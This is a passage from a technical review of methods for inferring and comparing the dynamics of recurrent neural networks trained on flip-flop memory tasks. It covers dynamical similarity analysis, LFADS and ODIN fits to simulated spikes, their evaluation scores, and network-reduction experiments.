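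Some of the similarity also comes from the task. The linear rule above has no input term, so the fit treats random pulses as part of the dynamics. Suppose a channel receives a pulse with probability p at each step, and the pulse is equally likely to set the bit to +1 or −1. The best prediction of the next output is then (1 − p) times the present output, because the average output after a pulse is zero. With p = 0.02, the fitted rule would have an eigenvalue of about 0.98 for each bit, even in a network that stores its bits perfectly. Every network that performs the task shares this eigenvalue, whatever its mechanism. The eigenvalue depends on the pulse rate, so a fair comparison also requires the same rate for both networks.

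DSA can also miss a large change in mechanism, such as the loss of all eight stable fixed points in the undirected HNC walks.

It is also unclear how much geometry a comparison should ignore. Versteeg and colleagues reported in 2025 that DSA may be able to disregard trivial nonlinear distortions of a network's activity. In 2026 they warned, based on Tolmachev and Engel's work, that differences in geometry can reflect different solutions to a task. They therefore provide both linear and nonlinear measures and let users decide which differences matter.

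Researchers are still revising the method and its tests. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a variant of DSA. *Beyond DSA* (2026) proposes a comparison based on conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate if a change of coordinates turns the paths of one into those of the other. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) proposes using well-understood simulated attractors to test similarity measures in general.

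### Recovering hidden dynamics from simulated recordings

Neuroscientists can record the spikes of many neurons but cannot observe the rule that governs their activity. They try to infer it by training a model to reproduce the recordings. With real data there is no way to check the inferred rule directly, but a flip-flop network can stand in for the brain because its rule is fully known. Versteeg and colleagues proceed as follows:

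1. They train a GRU on the three-bit task with noisy inputs.
2. They pick fewer than 100 of its units at random, convert each unit's activity into a firing rate, and draw random spikes at that rate.
3. They give a second model the spikes of some of these simulated neurons and train it to predict the activity of all of them.
4. They compare the second model's hidden activity and fixed points with those of the GRU.

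The main scores are versions of R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, and a measure of how well the model predicts spikes.

| Score | What it measures | Needs the true system |
|---|---|---|
| Rate R² | match between predicted and true firing rates | yes |
| Co-smoothing | prediction of spikes from neurons whose spikes the model did not receive | no |
| State R² | share of the model's hidden activity that a linear formula predicts from the true hidden activity | yes |
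| Cycle consistency | share of the model's hidden activity that a linear formula recovers from its own predicted rates | no |
| Input R² | share of the true input that a linear formula predicts from the inferred input | yes |

Neither Rate R² nor State R² is enough alone. Suppose the true system stores three independent bits, each with the same effect on the firing rates. A model that captures only the first bit has a Rate R² of about 1/3, but its State R² is perfect because all of its hidden activity has a counterpart in the true system.

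Suppose a model captures all three bits but adds a fourth, which has no counterpart in the true system and does not affect the predicted rates. The model's Rate R² is 1. If the extra bit has a tenth of the variance of each real bit, the State R² is 3/3.1, or about 0.97. Both scores are high, even though the model has 16 stable fixed points instead of eight.

#### Invented activity

A model can contain activity that the real system lacks, without penalty, if its readout ignores that activity. In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) measured this by fitting models with ten hidden dimensions and a linear readout to spikes from a three-dimensional system. About six of the ten dimensions had no effect on the predicted rates. Models with more than three dimensions still reproduced the data best, so a researcher who judged them by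 their predictions would have chosen a model with too many dimensions.

Their remedy is a model called ODIN, whose readout is approximately injective, meaning different hidden states produce different firing rates. The readout pads the hidden state with zeros until it has one entry per neuron, then makes 20 small learned changes that the model can undo to recover the hidden state. Because all hidden activity affects the predictions, invented activity tends to make them worse.

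The simulated data used to test ODIN came from the Arneodo system, not a flip-flop network. The Arneodo system is mildly chaotic, with three variables and three fixed points, and the team converted its variables nonlinearly into the firing rates of 12 neurons. With three hidden dimensions, the average State R² was 0.70 for a linear readout, 0.89 for an ordinary nonlinear one and 0.93 for ODIN. When the models had more dimensions than the true system, the ordinary nonlinear readout's score fell rapidly, while ODIN's remained high.

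Recovering the fixed points was a stricter test. Models with three dimensions and a linear readout reproduced all three fixed points near their true positions, but not the rotation around the central one. ODIN recovered both the positions and the eigenvalues of the fixed points.

A method that succeeds on the Arneodo system may still fail on a flip-flop. ODIN cannot represent external inputs, such as the pulses a flip-flop depends on. The team chose the Arneodo system partly because its trajectories often pass near its fixed points. In a flip-flop network, a full-size pulse can switch a bit without bringing the state near a saddle, so recordings may contain little information about the saddles.

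In 2026, Versteeg and colleagues used a flip-flop network to study invented activity, which is hidden activity that a model has but the true system lacks. They trained 35 neural ODEs on the network's simulated spikes, five at each of seven sizes from 2 to 64 hidden dimensions, and supplied the true inputs. Models with two dimensions predicted the firing rates poorly, as expected, since a linear readout cannot reproduce a cube from a plane. Larger models predicted the rates better but had more invented activity.

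The experiment also tested the scores themselves. Co-smoothing closely followed Rate R², and cycle consistency closely followed State R². This is encouraging for work on real recordings, where only co-smoothing and cycle consistency are available. But high cycle consistency does not rule out invented activity, because that activity can change the predicted rates by a negligible amount.

A further check compared the stability of the models with that of the original network, using the largest Lyapunov exponent. This exponent is the average rate at which nearby states move apart, and it is negative if they come together. It matched best in models with 8 to 16 dimensions, about the size at which accuracy stopped improving and invented activity began to increase.

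#### Memory mistaken for input

A model that must also infer the inputs can reproduce the activity perfectly and still have none of the right fixed points. Consider the one-bit unit from earlier:

dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u

Its input u consists of brief pulses, and it stores a bit at ±1.915. The same activity x(t) is also a solution of

dx/dt = −x + v

if the input v(t) equals 2 tanh(x(t)) + u(t) at every moment. This second system has no memory. Without input, its only fixed point is zero, and it stays at 1.915 only because v remains at 1.915. Recordings of x alone cannot distinguish the two systems. Versteeg and colleagues call this error "dynamical misattribution".

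They observed it with LFADS, a widely used model of neural recordings in which one part infers inputs and another generates the internal dynamics. The team fitted models to the simulated flip-flop spikes while varying the strength of a penalty on large or frequent inputs. With a weak penalty, some models inferred inputs that resembled the network's stored state, like v in the example. With a stronger penalty, the inferred inputs looked like pulses. When the penalty was too strong, the models no longer fit the data well.

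Models could produce hidden activity almost identical to the true network's whether their inputs were accurate or not, but only those with accurate inputs had the expected fixed points. In one model with inaccurate inputs, a search found no fixed points at the corners of the cube and no unstable ones anywhere. Many models with inaccurate inputs also had high co-smoothing and cycle consistency, so neither score would have revealed the error.

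Input R² does reveal it, but on the flip-flop task even this score must be interpreted carefully. On average, half of all random pulses repeat the value already stored. If these pulses leave no trace in the activity, a model can infer only the other half, which accounts for half of the input's variance. A model that reconstructed every bit flip perfectly would then score only about 0.5. The team therefore also compared the inferred inputs with the "effective" ones, the pulses that change a bit.

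Computing input R² requires the true inputs, which are rarely available for the brain. Versteeg and colleagues have no substitute that works without the true inputs. They expect that separating inputs from internal dynamics will require recordings from several brain areas and experiments that disturb neural activity.

### Simplifying networks

Tamura and Tanaka used flip-flops for a different purpose in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, which was to reduce a trained network to the simplest one that still has the required fixed points. Each network has 20 state variables, only some of which pass through a ReLU. With P ReLUs, the state space has at most 2ᴾ linear regions of the kind that SCYFI searches.

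The method has four steps:

1. Train a parent network with ten ReLUs.
2. Compute its fixed points exactly by checking all 1,024 regions.
3. Replace ReLUs with linear units one at a time, which merges neighbouring regions. Reject any replacement that would merge two regions that each contain a fixed point.
4. Retrain the reduced network from the parent's weights. Change the selected ReLUs gradually over the first 200 training steps, and train the network to match the parent's states as well as the correct outputs.

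The single-unit rule 0.5z + max(0, z) − 1, used earlier to illustrate exact search, shows why the third step rejects some replacements. It has a stable fixed point at −2 and an unstable one at 2. Replacing max(0, z) with z gives 1.5z − 1, which has only the unstable point, so the unit can no longer hold a stable state.

Since each region normally contains at most one fixed point, the number of fixed points sets a minimum number of ReLUs. A network needs at least four ReLUs for the nine points of the two-bit grid and at least five for the 27 points of the three-bit grid. The main comparison used four ReLUs for the two-bit task and six for the three-bit task.

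Tamura and Tanaka trained 30 parent networks for each task. They also trained networks of the smaller size from scratch (labeled "direct training" in the table).

| Network | Success, two bits | Success, three bits | Saddles matched, two bits | Saddles matched, three bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, ten ReLUs | not scored | not scored | 37% | 28% |
| Direct training | 48% | 29% | 30% | 24% |
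| Reduced and retrained | 92% | 78% | 55% | 41% |

A network counted as successful if it had exactly one stable fixed point for each memory, with outputs within 0.3 of the correct values. The criterion did not include saddles or task accuracy. The large gains therefore show that the method reliably produces small networks with the right memories, but the 78% of three-bit attempts that succeeded did not necessarily reproduce the whole grid of fixed points.

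The method also took less computation than a direct search on the two flip-flop tasks and two of the chaotic systems in the same study. The expected computation needed for a first success was about 2.7 to 4.3 times lower, even with the parent's training included.

#### What the saddle score measures

A saddle counted as matched if its outputs lay within 0.3 of a point on the grid and it had the right type. Because the method checks every region, the low scores must be due to saddles that lie away from their expected positions or have a different type, rather than to failed searches.

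The counting rule supports this. A network with bounded activity and eight stable points must have at least seven fixed points of the odd kind. The three-bit grid has 19 points besides the memories, so a score of 24% to 28% corresponds to about five of them. A typical network with that score must therefore have other unstable points that the score does not count.

A small change to the hand-built network shows how severe the score can be. Suppose each of its three units receives a constant input of 0.3, below the fold threshold of 0.533. Each unit keeps all three fixed points, but their outputs move from −1, 0 and 1 to about −0.95, −0.32 and 1.02. The eight memories stay well within the tolerance, but each of the 19 saddles has at least one unit at −0.32 instead of zero, just outside the tolerance. The network would match all eight memories and none of the saddles, although it still has all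 27 fixed points, with the same types and connections as before.

A method that described this network perfectly would therefore fail if judged against the ideal grid. The same problem affects comparisons between parents and reduced networks. The parents matched only 28% of the three-bit saddles, so a reduced network that kept its parent's saddles exactly in place would also score 28%. A score of 41% suggests that retraining moved the saddles towards the grid and away from the parent, which would make the reduced network more regular but less accurate as an explanation of the parent.

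Selection may account for part of the difference. The saddle scores for directly trained and retrained networks include only successful networks, but the parents did not have to be successful to be included. Comparing each reduced network with its own parent would avoid both problems.

The retrained networks generally made more errors than their parents. The accuracy measure excluded the moment of each pulse and the next three steps, so a slow response to pulses would not by itself explain the extra errors. In a separate comparison, training the reduced network to match the on–off pattern of its parent's ReLUs improved its match to the grid but increased its task error.

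### From the flip-flop to larger tasks

The reduction study also tested four chaotic systems with known equations. For a version of the Chua circuit with three scrolls, or connected loops of activity, the success rate was about 23% with direct training and 82% with reduction. With four scrolls it rose from 3% to 49%, but with five it rose only from 3% to 8%. On the Dadras system it rose from zero to 15%.

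The number of fixed points alone does not explain these differences. The five-scroll system and the two-bit grid both have nine, yet the method succeeded on the grid 92% of the time. The rule for success on the flip-flop checked only the four memories, whereas the rule for the five-scroll system required all nine fixed points and exactly nine regions. A method can therefore look much better on a flip-flop simply because the test is less strict.

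The Dadras system shows another limit of counting fixed points. Direct training nearly always produced the right number across a wide range of network sizes, but even in the larger networks, only about 60% of the true fixed points had a match in the right place.

Larger tasks and networks are also harder to analyze. The ideal grid has 3ⁿ points for n bits, so a ten-bit flip-flop would have 59,049, including 1,024 memories. The search for all permitted reductions took a median of 0.2 seconds for ten ReLUs and 10.2 seconds for 14. If the time kept growing at that rate, 30 ReLUs would take about two years. Stopping at the first suitable reduction would be faster, but a network with hundreds of nonlinear units would still need a different search strategy.

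Larger tasks can also lack the constant input that Sussillo and Barak's fixed-point analysis assumes. In one dataset in the Versteeg and colleagues collection, a network controls a simulated arm and receives continuous feedback about the arm's position. This input keeps changing and depends on the network's output, so fixed points at zero input would describe only part of the system.

The arm task also shows that a harder task is not always a better test of a method of analysis. A linear model failed on the flip-flop because it could not represent several stable states, but on the arm task its hidden activity appeared to capture the main structure of the true network's activity. Every model in that comparison received the true inputs, so the linear model could get much of this structure from them without learning the network's dynamics.

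A method that succeeds on the flip-flop can also fail on other tasks. LFADS produced hidden activity that closely resembled the flip-flop network's, but it misidentified the mechanism in another memory task. The true network in that task stored an item in the timing of an oscillation relative to a reference signal, while the fitted models appeared to store it in average firing rates, even though their State R² was above 0.9. As the models grew larger, State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92, while Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77.

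A Princeton thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, found similar limits using a task that requires a decision based on a series of clicks. State R² and cycle consistency were reliable only for low-dimensional models, and models could fit the data without preserving the time scales of the original network.

Versteeg and colleagues recommend the flip-flop only as the first of several tests, and warn that settings which recover its inputs are unlikely to work on datasets with different properties. Still, if a method cannot recover eight well-separated memories from plentiful simulated data, there is little reason to trust it with a more complex system.

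A method's success would be stronger evidence that it works if the tests also included unusual flip-flop networks, because a cube could come from the outputs alone, as with Jarne's plots. Eight stable points would be the wrong answer for the oscillating networks of Qian and Pehlevan and the drifting ones from the HNC study. A method that found them there would be recovering the structure of the task rather than the dynamics of the network.
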